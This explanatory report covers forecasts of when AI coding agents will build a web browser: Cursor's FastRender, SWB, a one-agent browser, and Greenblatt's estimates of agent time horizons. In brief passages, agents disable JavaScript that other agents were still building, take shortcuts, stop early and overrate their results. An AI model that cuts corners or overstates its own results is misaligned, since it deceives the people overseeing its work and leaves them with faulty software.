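# When AI will build large software such as a web browser on its own: the forecasts, and what the milestone says about AGI

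## Why a web browser became a test for AI, and how such forecasts are made

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to write, run and correct code without a person prompting it at each step. As these agents improved during 2025, programmers began to argue about how large a piece of software an agent could build, and several settled on the web browser as the example. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes a weblog on AI-assisted programming, chose it for a three-year forecast in January 2026, in *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends* (Willison, 2026). He chose it because a browser is among the most complicated software projects he can imagine, but comes with ready-made tests that make building one much easier.

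### What a browser does with a page

The browser starts by fetching the page. It looks up the server's numerical address, opens an encrypted connection and sends a request. The server may redirect the request or mislabel a file, in which case the browser has to infer the file's type from its content. *How modern browsers work*, by addyo, describes how Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome, carries out these steps.

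Next the browser parses the HTML, the markup that gives a page its structure, into a tree of objects called the DOM (Document Object Model). People write a lot of broken HTML, so the HTML Standard defines a parser that produces a tree from any input. For example, if an author opens a new block without first closing the paragraph it follows, the parser closes the paragraph. An engine that repaired the error differently could show a different page.

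The browser then reads the style rules, which are written in a language called CSS and set colours, fonts, sizes and positions. Several rules often conflict over the same element, so the browser has to rank them. It also has to pass some values down from parent elements and fill any remaining gaps with its own defaults.

Layout then calculates the position and size of every element. The calculation is awkward because a box may stretch to fit its contents while the contents take their width from the box, and because line breaks depend on the font's measurements. According to Chrome for Developers' *Inside look at modern web browser (part 3)*, Chrome has a whole team of engineers working on layout. To paint the page, the browser lists drawing commands in an order that stacks overlapping elements correctly. It also splits the page into layers and combines them on the screen, often with the graphics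 processor, so that when one layer moves it need not redraw the rest.

JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, affects all of these steps. A script can rewrite the page while the browser is still reading it, so by default the parser stops at each script and waits for it to run. Later changes may require new styling, layout and painting. Fast JavaScript engines also compile the code that runs most often into machine code. This compiled code relies on guesses, such as that a certain value is always a whole number, and the engine must be able to fall back to slower execution when a guess is wrong. Ladybird (2026), an independent open-source browser project, added such a compiler only in October 2026.

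Scripts also need functions to call, and browsers provide a very large set of them, the platform APIs, for storage, sound, location, background tasks and much else. One missing function can break a site. When the Ladybird browser's first alpha, an early test version, came out in November 2026, Willison (2026) reported in *Ladybird’s first alpha release* that most sites he tried worked, but one of his own tools would not start because the browser lacked a single function for background scripts.

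All of this code comes from strangers, and it runs on the same machine as the user's email and passwords. Chromium therefore confines page content to sandboxed processes that cannot reach the network directly. Ladybird also runs different tabs in different processes, but its developers do not promise security yet. Willison does not use it to sign in to sensitive accounts.

### Why so few engines exist

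A browser's engine turns a page's code into what the user sees. Practically every browser today uses Blink (Chrome, Edge, Opera and many others), WebKit (Safari) or Gecko (Firefox). Before Ladybird, the last wholly new engine for a commercial browser was EdgeHTML, which Microsoft released in 2015 and has since abandoned. The Finnish report *Ensimmäinen täysin uusi selain vuosikymmeneen julkaistiin* (Dawn.fi, 2026) attributes the scarcity of new engines to complexity alone, because a new engine has to support three decades of standards and the odd exceptions that have accumulated. Ladybird began in 2019 as part of an alternative operating system and took about seven years to reach its alpha.

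Open Hub, a site that measures open-source projects, counts 36.5 million lines of code in Chromium and 32.7 million in Firefox. *Lines of Code of various Open-Source Projects* (eklausmeier, 2024) puts Chrome at 31.0 million lines, the Linux kernel at 35.0 million, and Git, which most programmers use to track versions of their code, at 0.58 million.

Such counts are rough. The Linux distribution Debian lists 35.1 million lines of C++ alone in its Chromium package, nearly twice Open Hub's figure for C++. Chromium is also a mature product, and a program that displays ordinary pages can be far smaller. In *AI is building me a web browser*, Rašić (2026) had an agent write a browser in seven weeks. Excluding tests, it has about 400,000 lines, roughly 1% of Chromium.

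### Written standards and public tests

Anyone can look up how a web browser should behave, because standards bodies publish the rules for HTML, CSS and JavaScript in great detail. This makes a browser a better public test for AI than the enormous programs that banks and airlines run, which nobody proposes for that purpose.

Conformance tests let a machine check whether a browser follows those documents. A typical test loads a small page or runs a few lines of script and compares the result with what the standard requires. The main public set for browsers is the Web Platform Tests, or WPT, which the web-platform-tests project maintains so that browser makers can be confident their software is compatible with other browsers. It dates from 2010, according to *wpt an overview and history* (Sender, 2024), and its maintainers include people from Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla. In December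 2024 it held 56,552 tests with 1.8 million subtests, the individual checks inside a test. By the end of October 2026, Chrome passed 2,244,397 subtests, Firefox 2,189,315, Ladybird 2,184,722 and the preview version of Safari 2,172,990.

This is close to ideal for a coding agent. The agent changes the code, runs the tests, reads which ones fail and tries again, as often as the budget allows. This makes the work an easy-to-verify task, meaning that the agent can check the result automatically as it works, with little effort and without a person. Willison called the conformance suites "the cheat code" for this reason. He also noted that AI companies had spent 2025 training models on code by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful attempts and so depends on a clear test of success. In October 2026 Ladybird's developers gave agents WPT and asked them to fill in missing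 functions. Many small fixes raised the browser's passes from about 2.12 million to about 2.18 million in five days.

An agent can also check its work against an existing browser. It can write a test page, open it in Chromium and copy the behaviour without copying the code. Rašić, who deliberately ignores WPT, reports that all 2,745 elements on the BBC's page sit within two pixels of where Chromium puts them.

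A pass count is still only a rough measure of how well a browser works. The suite is an engineering tool whose contributors never tried to balance it across the web platform, so tests of text encoding, which are easy to generate, make up more of the total than their difficulty warrants. The count can also rise because the suite has grown. Ladybird (2025) gained 111,431 subtests in October 2025, mostly from an update that added 100,751 subtests to the suite. Real websites also do things that no standard describes. Many read the name a browser sends with each request and serve a poorer page, or none, to a browser they do not recognise. Ladybird (2026) dealt with this in January by adding "Chrome/140.0.0.0" to its identification, after which Gmail and Instagram delivered their modern versions.

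Most software has far fewer written requirements and public tests than a browser. A program that schedules shifts for a hospital ward, for example, depends on what the head nurse knows, such as which rules can be relaxed in a bad week and which two people should not share a night shift. She has never written this down, and some of it will occur to her only when she sees a schedule that is wrong. No public test suite covers her ward, so someone has to find out what she needs before an agent can check its work. Willison makes a related point about his own trade, saying that AI is taking over the work of turning a detailed specification into code and that "everything else" remains.

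### Coding agents, harnesses and autonomy

A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called a harness, gives it tools, memory and instructions. When the model outputs a command, such as an edit to a file or a test run, the harness executes it and returns the result, and the model then outputs the next command.

Some harnesses coordinate many agents. For FastRender, an experimental browser from the software company Cursor, the engineer Wilson Lin used planning agents to split the work into tasks and worker agents to carry them out. In *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, an interview published by Willison (2026), Lin said that about 2,000 agents ran at once at the peak. Willison also mentions a judge agent that decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was complete. The harness let the agents check their work against copies of the web standards in the project's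 files, compare screenshots with a reference image, and use a strict compiler that rejects many kinds of faulty code.

Software described as "built with AI" can involve very different amounts of human work. In early 2026 Andreas Kling, Ladybird's founder, used agents to translate part of its JavaScript engine into Rust. The job took two weeks instead of the months he would have expected, produced about 25,000 lines and broke none of the 52,898 tests in test262, the conformance suite for JavaScript. Kling (2026), in *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI*, called it "human-directed, not autonomous code generation". He decided what to translate and in what order, and steered the agents with hundreds of small prompts.

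An agent works autonomously when no human makes technical decisions during the work, though a human may still set the goal and the rules. Lin's system meets this definition while it runs because the operator can stop it but cannot redirect it. Rašić tells his agent which websites should work and which code it may not reuse. When it asks him a technical question, he tells it to do whatever it recommends. He did step in once, in the first days, when his agents kept editing the same files and spent much of their time resolving the conflicts. He ordered one agent to work on one thing at a time, which he calls a management decision, though a stricter judge might call it technical.

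### How a milestone forecast works

A milestone forecast names an event and gives the probability that it will happen by various dates. To be useful, it also needs resolution criteria, the written conditions for deciding whether the event has happened. Willison first predicted that someone would build "a full web browser mostly using AI assistance" within three years. Nineteen days later, Willison (2026) kept the target year, 2029, but changed the event to a "production-grade" browser built by a small team. He gave no resolution criteria for either version.

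Ladybird shows why that matters. One could count a browser as full once it passes a set share of WPT. Apple already requires alternative engines to pass at least 90% of the tests, according to trulyflawed's *ladybird passing 90 percent web platform tests*. Ladybird meets that threshold, but it still crashes sometimes and promises its users no security. Its developers relied heavily on agents in 2026, but people had already worked on it for years, so whether AI "mostly" built it depends on what one counts. It also uses existing libraries for 2D drawing, text shaping and video decoding. A question that required a browser built from scratch, without reusing an existing product's code or core components, would need a rule on whether those libraries are allowed.

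Once the event is defined, a careful forecaster gives the probability that it will have happened by each date. The median is the date at which this probability reaches 50%. The invented figures below show three forecasters who might all mention 2029 to a journalist.

| Claim | By end of 2027 | By end of 2028 | By end of 2029 | By end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "By 2029" | 55% | 80% | 95% | 99% |
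| "Median 2029" | 20% | 38% | 50% | 80% |
| "Not before 2029" | 1% | 3% | 10% | 45% |

Suppose one forecaster says "by 2029", is nearly certain that the browser will arrive by the end of that year, and has a median estimate of 2027. Another says "not before 2029", which rules out the earlier years but commits to little about the later ones, and has a median after 2035. The first forecaster is badly wrong if the browser arrives in 2031, and the second is wrong if it arrives in 2027. "By 2029" is also ambiguous, since some people mean the start of the year and others the end, and without a stated probability readers can't tell whether the forecaster is 60% or 95% sure.

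Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, has no agreed test. People hope that milestones such as building a web browser will show how far AI has come, because human teams need years to build a browser and anyone can download and try the result. They disagree about how close such work is. Some think AI can already carry out very large projects if the results are easy to check. Others estimate when AI will manage longer projects by extrapolating from the time horizon of current models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A third group expects dependable autonomous work to take much longer to arrive, even if agents do well on browsers before then.

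## What happened when AI agents were set to build a browser

Willison gave his forecast on a podcast and published it on 8 January 2026. He was answering programmers who say that language models can manage toy projects but nothing large and serious. He thought that within three years events would disprove this so thoroughly that nobody would still argue about it. He chose a browser as his example because coding agents do best when given a concrete goal to iterate towards.

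He later gave the date as "by 2029", and Goldman's (2026) Fortune report, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, used the same words. Some retellings changed this to "not before 2029", which turns the latest date he expected into the earliest.

Early browsers arrived almost at once. By 19 January Willison had seen two attempts, HiWave (a new Rust engine announced on Reddit) and Cursor's FastRender. "I may have been off by three years," wrote Willison (2026) in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. FastRender was more or less the quality he had had in mind, so by "full web browser" he had meant something fairly modest. He did not expect such projects to compete with Chrome or Firefox any time soon. Eight days later, in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, Willison (2026) changed his forecast to a more demanding one, a production-grade browser built by a small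 team, and that forecast is still open.

### FastRender: thousands of agents for a week

Wilson Lin started FastRender around November 2025 as a personal project, to see what the newest models could do with a much harder task than usual. He told Willison that single agents made good progress, which encouraged him to try many at once. But *Towards self-driving codebases*, a later account from Cursor, says that the size of the task overwhelmed the single agent. The project became official research at Cursor into how large groups of agents work together, and Lin never meant the browser to be a product.

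Lin's first design gave every agent the same rank. The agents coordinated through a shared file, where each one checked what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. A lock stopped two agents from claiming the same task. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that agents held the lock for too long, never released it or crashed while holding it, and that twenty agents got through about as much work as two or three. Lin then removed the lock and let agents read the file freely, but the system rejected an agent's update if the file had changed since that agent last read it.

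The second version was sturdier, but with nobody in charge, the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. No agent took responsibility for a hard problem or a whole feature, so the work went on for long periods without progress.

Lin next tried the design with planners, workers and a judge. A planner can start more planners for particular areas, while a worker focuses only on its own task. Every cycle begins with fresh agents, because agents that run for a long time tend to drift from the goal. Lin also tried adding an agent to check quality and resolve conflicts between workers, but it held up the others, so he removed it.

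This design could scale to 2,000 agents because each large machine ran about 300 of them on its own part of the browser. Lin showed Willison one machine that was working on CSS, 46 hours into a run, with nine planners and 111 tasks in progress. Lin said the planners divided the work well enough that most changes did not conflict.

The longest run lasted about a week, within a research project of about three weeks. Lin left the agents alone during a run, but between runs he did a lot of technical work on the harness and the instructions. He reports that the wording of the instructions mattered more than either the harness or the model. In his comparison of models, GPT-5.2 kept going longest, while Claude Opus 4.5 tended to stop early and take shortcuts.

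On 19 January Willison compiled FastRender, the browser the agents had built, on his Mac and opened Google's home page and his own weblog. Both were legible and looked mostly correct, but a huge plus sign floated near Google's search button, and a closing quotation mark appeared several times on the weblog. A few days later Lin showed him GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN, all usable if a little slow. None of these pages ran JavaScript, because one of the agents had switched it off while others were still building the engine for it. Jonas Nelle, a Cursor engineer, told Goldman that he "wouldn't download it and delete Chrome today".

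Reports of FastRender's size range from one million lines of code to more than three million, mostly because people counted different things. Lin's post gives over a million lines, and Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, claimed more than three million the same week. Willison's figure in late January was about 1.6 million. *Cursor is using AI to build the next Cursor* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Cursor's chief operating officer spoke in April of 1.3 million lines in six days. It puts the whole repository at 3.16 million lines, which includes other people's code, test files, the agents' scratch folders and generated documentation.

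Nobody outside Cursor knows exactly what the browser cost to build. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) cites an estimate that building it took 10 to 20 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. At list prices, that many tokens would cost several million dollars.

### Did it work when Cursor announced it?

Truell wrote on X that the browser "kind of works", and the post drew over six million views. Two days after Cursor's announcement, a programmer who goes by embedding-shapes tried to compile the code and got 34 errors. embedding-shapes then found that none of the latest 100 commits (saved changes in the project's history) compiled, as reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (2026). The repository had no build instructions, and Cursor had not named any version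 that worked. The minimum embedding-shapes expected was not a rival to Chrome but a program that compiles and can display a trivial page.

Lin answered that the harness sometimes left the code incomplete but did converge, and he published a newer version that compiled. He later told Willison that he had accepted small errors on purpose, because thousands of agents would spend their time waiting for one another if every commit had to compile. He said that new errors appeared at a steady rate and that the agents usually fixed them within a few commits.

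This explains part of what embedding-shapes found. At their peak, the agents made thousands of commits an hour. At that pace, the latest 100 of the project's nearly 30,000 commits would cover only a few minutes of work, which is too little to show that FastRender never ran. Another developer got a version running after two hours of fixing errors, though some pages took a minute to load. The criticism of the announcement still stands, because Cursor had told millions of people about a browser that they could not check.

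It is also unclear who repaired the code. On the forum Hacker News, embedding-shape (the same critic, under a slightly different user name) pointed out that the names and email addresses on the commits changed around the time of the repair, and that at least one came from a rented server. The critic suspected people had patched the code by hand. If so, the version Willison tried was not wholly the agents' work.

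### Was it from scratch?

Truell had said that the rendering engine was "from-scratch" and came with a custom JavaScript engine. Readers on Hacker News checked the project's list of dependencies (the outside code it uses) and found Servo's HTML parser, CSS parser and style-matching code. Servo is an open-source engine that Mozilla started. They also found Taffy, a library that calculates two of the main kinds of CSS layout, and QuickJS, a small JavaScript engine. Some concluded that FastRender was only a wrapper around Servo.

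That goes too far, because the list shows which outside code a project uses but not how much of the work that code does. Lin replied that the agents themselves were writing the document tree, the rules for resolving conflicting styles, most kinds of layout, the painting and the text handling. Gregory Terzian, a Servo maintainer and one of FastRender's harshest critics, agreed that the agents had not just wired up existing parts or copied an existing engine. Buntz's statement that FastRender "uses Mozilla's Servo engine" is too strong, because FastRender uses Servo's parsers and style matching but has its own layout code.

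"From scratch" is also too strong, because Taffy does work that is central to a browser engine. Lin told Willison that the agents had chosen almost all the dependencies, and that he had never told them which parts to write themselves. The agents kept their own modified copy of Taffy, and Lin said a new experiment would remove it. He later proposed a looser standard, under which a project may use any library that other major browsers use.

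The JavaScript engine is harder to judge. Cursor said it was developing its own in a folder called ecma-rs, which began as a copy of an engineer's personal JavaScript parser. The build instructions in *FastRender*, Lin's repository, fetch that folder. One reader who skimmed the code found two engines, QuickJS and the home-made one, with logic to choose between them, but couldn't tell whether either worked. Lin said one agent had needed JavaScript before the others had finished the engine, so it brought in QuickJS as a stopgap.

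### The objection from Servo

Terzian criticized the code's design, calling it "a tangle of spaghetti". On Hacker News, where he writes as polyglotfacto, he gave an example. The HTML Standard requires a browser to finish each task, such as responding to a click, and then run any small follow-up jobs that scripts have left waiting. FastRender's code treated redrawing the page as separate from ordinary tasks. According to Terzian, the standard defines redrawing as a task like any other, so the follow-up jobs must run after it too. A browser that gets this wrong can run a page's scripts in the wrong order.

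FastRender's agents had the text of the standard in their own files, but they still built the wrong thing and confidently explained it in code comments. Terzian concluded that turning web standards into a working design takes human judgement, and that agents without supervision "cannot write a browser/engine, or any other complex software". He thought that people could build an engine with AI if experts made the design decisions at every level and left the agents to fill in variations on established patterns. He also said that someone who knows the code should review the results, and that a judge agent can't replace that person.

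Others were disappointed by how little the code did for its size. Oliver Medhurst, a former Mozilla engineer who takes part in the JavaScript standards committee, was impressed that the agents could manage so much code at all, even poorly. But he said in The Register's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale* that Ladybird and Servo do much more in about a million lines each. Software Improvement Group, which sells code analysis, ran FastRender through its own tool and placed it among the 5% of systems hardest to maintain.

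### One person, one agent, three days

embedding-shapes was annoyed enough by the excitement over FastRender to build a browser too. The result, one-agent-one-browser, took three days. One person directed a single agent, OpenAI's Codex, and together they produced about 20,000 lines of Rust. The project uses no third-party Rust libraries at all, though it does rely on Windows, macOS and Linux to draw text and decode images.

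Willison downloaded the one-megabyte program and used it to open the same blog he had used to test FastRender. Everything was in the right place, and the colour gradients and a small vector icon rendered correctly. One image was missing, apparently because of an intermittent bug. He found the code fairly readable.

Willison had assumed that a browser would take an elaborate harness and millions of lines of code. This program was, by his figures, about one-eightieth the size of FastRender, and it displayed his weblog about as well. FastRender attempted far more, including its own JavaScript engine, so the two are not equal achievements. But people had seen FastRender do little besides display pages, which turned out not to require 2,000 agents. Willison wrote on Hacker News that he was still waiting for concrete evidence that swarms of agents are worthwhile.

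FastRender was built more autonomously, though, than the browser Willison credits to "one agent driven by a talented engineer", since that browser had a programmer involved throughout. The engineer's project is good evidence of what an expert can do with an agent in three days, but it provides little evidence of what the agent would have done alone.

### SWB: one agent for seven weeks

For about a year and a half, Senko Rašić tested new models by asking each for a small game, described in one sentence. The newest models could do this easily. He wanted to know how a completely autonomous system behaves over time on a large project, so in early October 2026 he told Claude to build a browser, which he calls SWB.

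His rules bar the agent from copying code from existing browsers or using a finished engine such as Servo, Blink or V8 (Chrome's JavaScript engine). It may use general-purpose libraries, for instance to decode images, but must write anything specific to browsers itself. It must also record every source it draws on, including blog posts. He thus decided in advance most of what people argued about with FastRender, where Lin had left the choice to the agents.

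The agent made every other technical decision, including the choice of Rust. Rašić gave it a list of things he wanted to do, such as reading the BBC and Ars Technica, posting on Hacker News, and using Wikipedia, OpenStreetMap and GitHub. He has never looked at the code, and he couldn't review it because he doesn't know Rust.

The project nearly failed in its first days because Claude's parallel agents kept interfering with each other. Lin had solved a similar problem with planners, but Rašić allowed only one agent to work at a time. The agent now writes, reviews, integrates and tests each feature before starting the next. It still passes parts of a task to helper agents and uses cheaper models for simple work. Rašić says the project has gone smoothly but slowly since then.

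SWB was also cheap to build. Rašić pays $100 a month for a Claude subscription and used only the capacity he had left over each week. He estimates that the same work would have cost $7,000 to $10,000 at the prices Anthropic charges developers. If that estimate and the one for FastRender are both roughly right, SWB cost a few hundred times less than FastRender. But SWB was built with much newer models, and Lin was paying to study the harness, so the comparison is better evidence of what a browser like this costs now than of which method is more efficient.

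SWB has 400,000 lines of browser code, and the agent wrote another 500,000 lines of tests. Rašić regularly uses it to read websites, and his article opens with a screenshot of it displaying a post on X. It runs JavaScript with its own engine, an interpreter without the compiler that makes JavaScript fast in other browsers.

Complex web applications still work badly in SWB, mainly because it lacks many of the functions that scripts call. Rašić expects adding them to be "a really long slog". SWB also stores nothing on disk, so it forgets every login when he closes it. He takes advantage of this by using it as a private browser, with a menu item in his main browser that opens links in SWB. SWB runs only on Linux.

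So far, SWB is good evidence that an agent can build a usable reading browser alone, but weak evidence about how sound its engine is. Terzian said that unsupervised agents would produce only chaos, yet an agent without technical supervision built a browser that its owner, Rašić, uses. The code had also reached 400,000 lines without becoming unmanageable, as far as he can tell from outside. However, all of this is his own account, and he chose the sites that the agent worked to make look right. He also opens random links in the browser, which is a somewhat better test. The code is public, so someone like Terzian could check whether the browser redraws pages in the order the standard requires, but there seems to be no independent review yet.

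### Later attempts and the missing test scores

Another project, pierrelf.com's *we (web engine)*, is an experiment to find the limits of Claude. It applies a stricter definition of "from scratch" than any of the three. It uses no outside Rust packages, so even the encryption, font handling and image decoding are new. The first commit, by Le Fevre with Claude Opus 4.6 as co-author, divided the engine into 15 parts and included a guide for agents. The plan was ambitious, but these details don't show how well the browser displays pages.

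The Web Platform Tests would be the obvious way to compare all these projects, but none of the three main attempts seems to have a published score. Software Improvement Group examined FastRender's code but did not run conformance tests. The lack of scores is odd, given that Willison expected the tests to make a browser feasible.

Ladybird, a browser built mostly by people, gives an idea of what is missing. At the end of October it passed about 97% as many subtests as Chrome, but its developers still spent much of 2026 on things that a page-drawing demonstration never needs. Its monthly reports list download management, browsing history, sandboxing, browser profiles and private browsing. In June the project also changed how it accepts code because it was preparing to ship to real users. A production-grade browser needs all of this work, and a high test score would not show whether a team had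 done it.

### Has it been done?

The table compares the three attempts and Ladybird on five things that people might mean when they say someone has "built a browser".

| | FastRender (January 2026) | one-agent-one-browser (January 2026) | SWB (November 2026) | Ladybird alpha (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own engine | Partly: borrowed parsers and some layout | Yes, for HTML and CSS | Yes, by its owner's account | Yes |
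| Working JavaScript | No, switched off | None reported | Partly: slow, many functions missing | Yes, a few functions missing |
| Human technical input | None during runs; unclear for the repaired build | Yes, one engineer throughout | Almost none | Yes, throughout |
| Conformance score | None published | None published | None published | About 97% of Chrome's passes |
| Daily use | No | No | Its owner, for reading | Early testers |

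FastRender failed embedding-shapes's minimum standard, a program that compiles and displays a simple page, on 16 January but met it by 19 January. Willison's first forecast also came true that month, if we accept his word that FastRender was about what he had in mind, though few people would call a browser without JavaScript "full". The first AI-built browser with working JavaScript, its own engine and no human programmer was SWB in November, if Rašić's description is accurate. No AI-built browser has yet met a standard that includes a good conformance score or safe everyday use by strangers.

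Willison's revised forecast no longer requires that AI do most of the work. It can be met by "a small team using AI assistance," which Ladybird already has. If Ladybird becomes safe and stable enough for ordinary users by 2029, the forecast will have come true as written, even though agents joined the project late. A test of whether agents can build such a browser themselves would also need to limit how much of the code and how many of the design decisions come from people.

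## The view that large, easily checked projects are already within reach

In April 2026, half a year before Rašić set Claude to work on SWB, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued that AI could already do very large software projects as long as the results were easy to check. He made the case in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), where SWE stands for software engineering. He tentatively estimated that, as of 1 March, the 50% time horizon of public models on such projects, meaning the project length they complete about half the time, was between a month and several years.

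Greenblatt's estimate only covers projects that an agent can check easily and cheaply and that need few ideas that aren't already on the internet. He also assumes a good harness and a budget of about what a human would cost for the same work. He expected that by the end of 2026 the horizon on these projects would be years to decades at a 50% success rate, but only hours or days at 90%.

These figures are much higher than the usual measurements. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents on tasks of known length, put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in February. Greenblatt thought the horizon on easily checked projects was about 20 times longer than on METR's tasks, which would be about six working weeks. He also thought it plausible that it was more than 100 times longer, which would be more than seven months. He had previously expected it to be only about four times longer.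 On tasks picked at random from the daily work of an AI company, he thinks the horizon is two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, which would be a few hours for the same model.

Several models released that winter had been better than Greenblatt expected. He had also seen agents complete work that would take people months or years, including a C compiler that Claude wrote almost by itself. Some of these tasks had no solution online, so the models could not have memorised one. Results on Epoch AI's MirrorCode benchmark fit his argument well, according to *Monday AI Radar 22*.

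### Why checking helps so much

Some projects, unlike a browser, don't come with tests, so the agent may start by writing its own for what the finished program should do. It then fixes whatever fails until the budget runs out. If it makes a bad decision early on, a failing test will probably reveal the problem while the agent can still fix it. The tests themselves may be wrong, so Greenblatt suggests having several AIs write separate sets, or having the agent improve them as it works.

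AI companies can also train models on the same tests, because any task a computer can grade can become an environment for reinforcement learning (METR, 2026). Easily checked work therefore has an advantage both when the company trains the model and when the agent does the job.

Greenblatt thinks the second advantage is much bigger. If a company knows the answer to a maths problem, it can mark a model's attempts and train on them, but an agent that doesn't know the answer can't tell whether it has got the problem right. Greenblatt's impression is that AI does only somewhat better on tasks like this than on tasks that are hard for anyone to check, and much better on tasks where the agent can check the work itself.

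The method also depends on being able to improve the program in small steps. Greenblatt says this is harder with software that relies on clever algorithms or has many interacting parts running at once. Much other software is mostly a long list of tasks.

A browser contains both kinds of software. Most of the functions that scripts call are specified separately and already have tests, which is why Ladybird's agents could add so many in five days. A fast JavaScript compiler, or a secure division of the browser into processes, is closer to the kind of software that Greenblatt considers hard to build step by step. He also limits his claim to programs that an agent can operate through typed commands, without looking at a screen. A browser's output is a picture, but an agent can avoid looking at it by comparing the positions of elements with Chromium's, as Rašić's agent does.

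### A worked example of error repair

Suppose a project takes 1,000 steps, the agent gets 1% of steps wrong, and a single error left in place ruins the project. If the agent never catches an error, its chance of success is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.004%. If it makes just as many errors but catches and repairs 99% of them, only one step in 10,000 leaves an error behind. Its chance of success is then 0.9999 to the power of 1,000, or about 90%.

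Under the same assumptions, the agent finishes half of the projects whose length is about 0.69 divided by the rate of uncaught errors. That rate is the error rate times the share of errors the agent misses.

| Errors caught and repaired | Chance of finishing 1,000 steps | Steps finished half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 50% | 0.7% | 138 |
| 75% | 8% | 277 |
| 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 99% | 90% | about 6,900 |
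| 99.9% | 99% | about 69,000 |

Greenblatt expects horizons on these projects to grow faster than exponentially, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the one before. In the table, catching 50% of its errors doubles the agent's horizon from 69 steps to 138. The next doubling takes only another 25 percentage points, and the one after that 12.5. If the share of errors caught rises by the same number of points every year, the doublings speed up, and an agent that catches every error has no limit on its horizon. Greenblatt thinks this acceleration starts earlier on easily checked work because mistakes there are easier to find and fix.

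The share of errors caught might not rise that steadily, though, because the last few are probably the hardest to catch. If the number of missed errors halves at regular intervals, the horizon grows at an ordinary exponential rate. Greenblatt believes faster growth has already begun, but he bases this on how much agents could do by early 2026 and gives no measurements for these projects over time.

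The example also treats errors as independent, each with the same chance of being found. But an agent that misunderstands a requirement may write the same misunderstanding into its test, which will then pass however often the agent runs it. The redrawing mistake that Terzian found in FastRender may have been this kind of error. More rounds of work don't help with such errors unless the tests come from somewhere else. A browser project can use the Web Platform Tests, which were written by people.

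Repairs can also cause new errors, and they cost money. But the example is too harsh in assuming that one error ruins everything, since people use software with bugs every day.

Most importantly, the example ignores differences between projects. If every step of every project carried the same risk, an agent's 90% horizon (the project length it finishes 90% of the time) would be about one-seventh of its 50% horizon. A 50% horizon of a year would then mean a 90% horizon of seven or eight weeks. Greenblatt expects a much larger gap, with a 50% horizon of years and a 90% horizon of hours or days. He attributes failures mostly to some projects being harder for the AI than others, and less to bad luck on a given attempt.

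An agent might complete nearly all of 80 month-long projects but fail another 20 however often it tries, because each contains a problem it can't solve. Its success rate would be about 80%, which easily passes a 50% standard but fails a 90% one. Getting better at repairing errors on the first 80 wouldn't change that. Someone using the agent also needs to know which group their project belongs to, and they can't learn that from the 50% horizon.

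### Greenblatt's own trials

Greenblatt wrote a harness for AI agents and gave them two easily checked software projects, each of which he thought would take people between 3 and 30 person-years. He judged that the agents did 3 to 12 months' worth of useful work, which is between about 1% and a third of a project. On one project, the agents' program beat or nearly beat a large commercial program in some respects, but it lacked features and had various bugs. On the other, the agents seemed likely to produce something impressive but mostly worse than the best open-source program of its type. The code quality was low, though he later found ways to improve it.

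Before starting, he spent one or two hours writing guidance on what to pursue, which measures of success to use and what infrastructure to build on. He reused much of this for other tasks. During the work he reminded the agents which measures mattered most, told them to keep going when they wanted to stop, and had to ask them to clean up their code, which his instructions already required. He calls the work more or less fully autonomous, which is fair compared with ordinary programming. But choosing measures and infrastructure is a technical decision, and Rašić seems to have left more such decisions to his agent.

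The agents often chose the wrong thing to work on next and tended to declare the job finished before trying any difficult improvements. Greenblatt says many of their mistakes would be obvious to a person who barely knew the project. He thinks 15 minutes of human advice a day would help a lot, although the agents weren't very good at using advice. On these projects, the bad choices only slowed the work down, because the agents could keep going until they had made up for them.

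He also tried a problem in AI research that was easy to check but needed good ideas, because other people had already optimised what he wanted to improve. The agents made somewhere between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of progress. They spent most of their time on small adjustments, struggled to decide which ideas deserved attention and waited for experiments to finish. This supports his view that easy checking is not enough when a task depends on new ideas, although it is only one task and he picked a hard one.

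In small AI safety projects that were harder to check, the agents could do work that would take a person a day to a few weeks. The main obstacle was poor judgment, as the agents made bad choices and overrated their results. Greenblatt often made up for this by having them work far more thoroughly than a person with better judgment would need to. He believes AI judgment is improving considerably more slowly than the ability to carry out tasks.

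The trials are useful evidence because Greenblatt describes the failures in as much detail as the successes. But he doesn't name the two software projects, so other people can't compare the programs or check his estimate of how long the work would have taken a human. His range for the horizon is also very wide, and the trials fit the lower part best, since the agents did months of work on projects that needed years and finished neither.

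### What this would mean for AI research

Greenblatt is mainly interested in when AI will take over the work of improving AI. One of his milestones is AI R&D parity, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human researchers and programmers than go back to the AI of 2020. In spring 2026 he estimated a 30% chance of parity by the end of 2028. He put the chance of full automation by then at about 26%, up from around 15% before these results. He defines full automation as the point at which losing all those people would slow progress by only about 5%.

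This was a large change from the year before. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he had written that full automation before 2028 would mostly require a trend-breaking breakthrough. By 2026 he had seen much faster progress on one kind of task than he had thought likely. Even so, his median for AI R&D parity was early 2031, and he warned that his numbers were unstable. In the week before publication he had moved somewhat towards later dates.

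The forecaster gives only a 30% chance of parity within three years, even though he thinks AI can do a year's worth of programming, because most AI research doesn't meet his conditions. Testing an idea for training a large model can require a very expensive experiment, and someone has to choose the idea and interpret the result. Agents can already do some of the surrounding work, such as building well-specified internal tools or writing a faster version of an experiment that a researcher has described exactly. If they did only this work extremely well, the company would speed up for a while and then have to wait for something else.

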